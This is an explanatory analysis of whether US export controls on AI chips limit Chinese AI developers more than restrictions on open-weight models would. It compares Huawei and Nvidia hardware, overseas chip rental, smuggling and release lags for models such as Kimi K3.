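Huawei's chips are more competitive at generating answers, where memory speed matters most, than at training, where arithmetic matters more. Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's B300 offer about the same memory speed per dollar, but the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. These comparisons assume a price of $20,000 for the 950DT, because no authoritative price is available.

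Software widens the difference. DeepSeek's engineers could spend months adapting their code to serve one finished model, and the work would help every time someone used the model. Researchers who train new models keep changing their code, so they run into new bugs. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable" and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

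Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports, though, that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs. The Chinese delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim and several others. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese developers can already train large models without Nvidia, although they probably pay more and wait longer.

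### Whether chip controls limit Chinese models more than open-weight restrictions would

In his reply to the July open letter, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that China "cannot build more powerful models than the US without US chips". The argument relies on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve predictably as developers use more compute to train them.

Restricting open weights would clearly do less than chip controls, because it would barely affect training. If American companies could no longer download K3, Moonshot would still have the same researchers and accelerators, though it would lose some revenue from American hosts. How much the chip controls achieve is harder to judge.

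The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Despite a large difference in hardware, the best Chinese open-weight models have stayed close to the frontier. By Raschka's measure, their lag at release shrank from 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 to 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a developer with one-fourteenth of its rival's compute would need about two years and five months to match the rival's current model. One-fourteenth is roughly the ratio of Horinger's compute to Colossus 2's. A lag of two or three months means that Chinese developers have better methods, more compute than Horinger suggests, or a shortcut such as distillation. They probably have some of each. But Moonshot publishes its designs, so American laboratories can use the same methods on far more hardware.

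Chinese companies rent much of the extra compute abroad. They were due to have remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to the *South China Morning Post* figures in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The 2026 figure is larger than Huawei's output for the year and about 12 times the capacity of Horinger.

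Smuggling is harder to measure, and outsiders can't easily check accusations such as the White House's against Moonshot. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a system of customer checks to enforce its rules. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

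On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to restrict overseas rental by requiring licences for advanced chips sent to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). The rule takes effect after 90 days, in mid-February. If it applies only when chips are shipped, Chinese customers could keep renting chips already abroad, and the rule's effect would grow gradually. The rule should not affect the Lyon company, but it shows that the department can restrict remote access without waiting for Congress.

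Beijing is also responsible for part of the shortage. Washington still allows some sales of Nvidia's older H200 to China, but Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. This protects Huawei's home market and pushes Chinese developers towards the overseas data centres that Washington is now restricting.

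Relaxing the American controls could make a large difference if Beijing let companies buy the chips. CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so three million of them would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output. CFR overstates Nvidia's lead when it claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch AI's figures, a thirteenfold increase would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's 2026 output.

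Congress may tighten the controls further. One of the bills that Scott backed would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The controls risk giving Chinese companies more reason to improve their own chips and software, and DeepSeek published its Ascend code partly to help other teams do this. But Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, so the controls should keep limiting training for several years, even if serving models on Ascend becomes routine much sooner.

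The next few Chinese releases will help test the chip controls. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the US government and American laboratories acting against smuggling, overseas rental and distillation at the same time, and gives an illustration in which the American lead grows from three to six months up to nine. If the next flagship models from Moonshot and DeepSeek are still only two or three months behind in late 2027, the controls will look much weaker than their supporters expect. If the lag grows to nine months, chips will be a likely cause, though the new measures against distillation could also have contributed.

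Chip controls also limit how many customers a Chinese developer can serve, but publishing a model's weights lets other companies serve it too. When Moonshot ran short of compute after launching K3, releasing the weights let American hosts run the model on Nvidia accelerators that Moonshot might not be allowed to buy. A ban on hosting K3 in the United States would remove that capacity. Restricting open weights could therefore reduce the reach of Chinese models, but would do little to stop Moonshot from training a better model.
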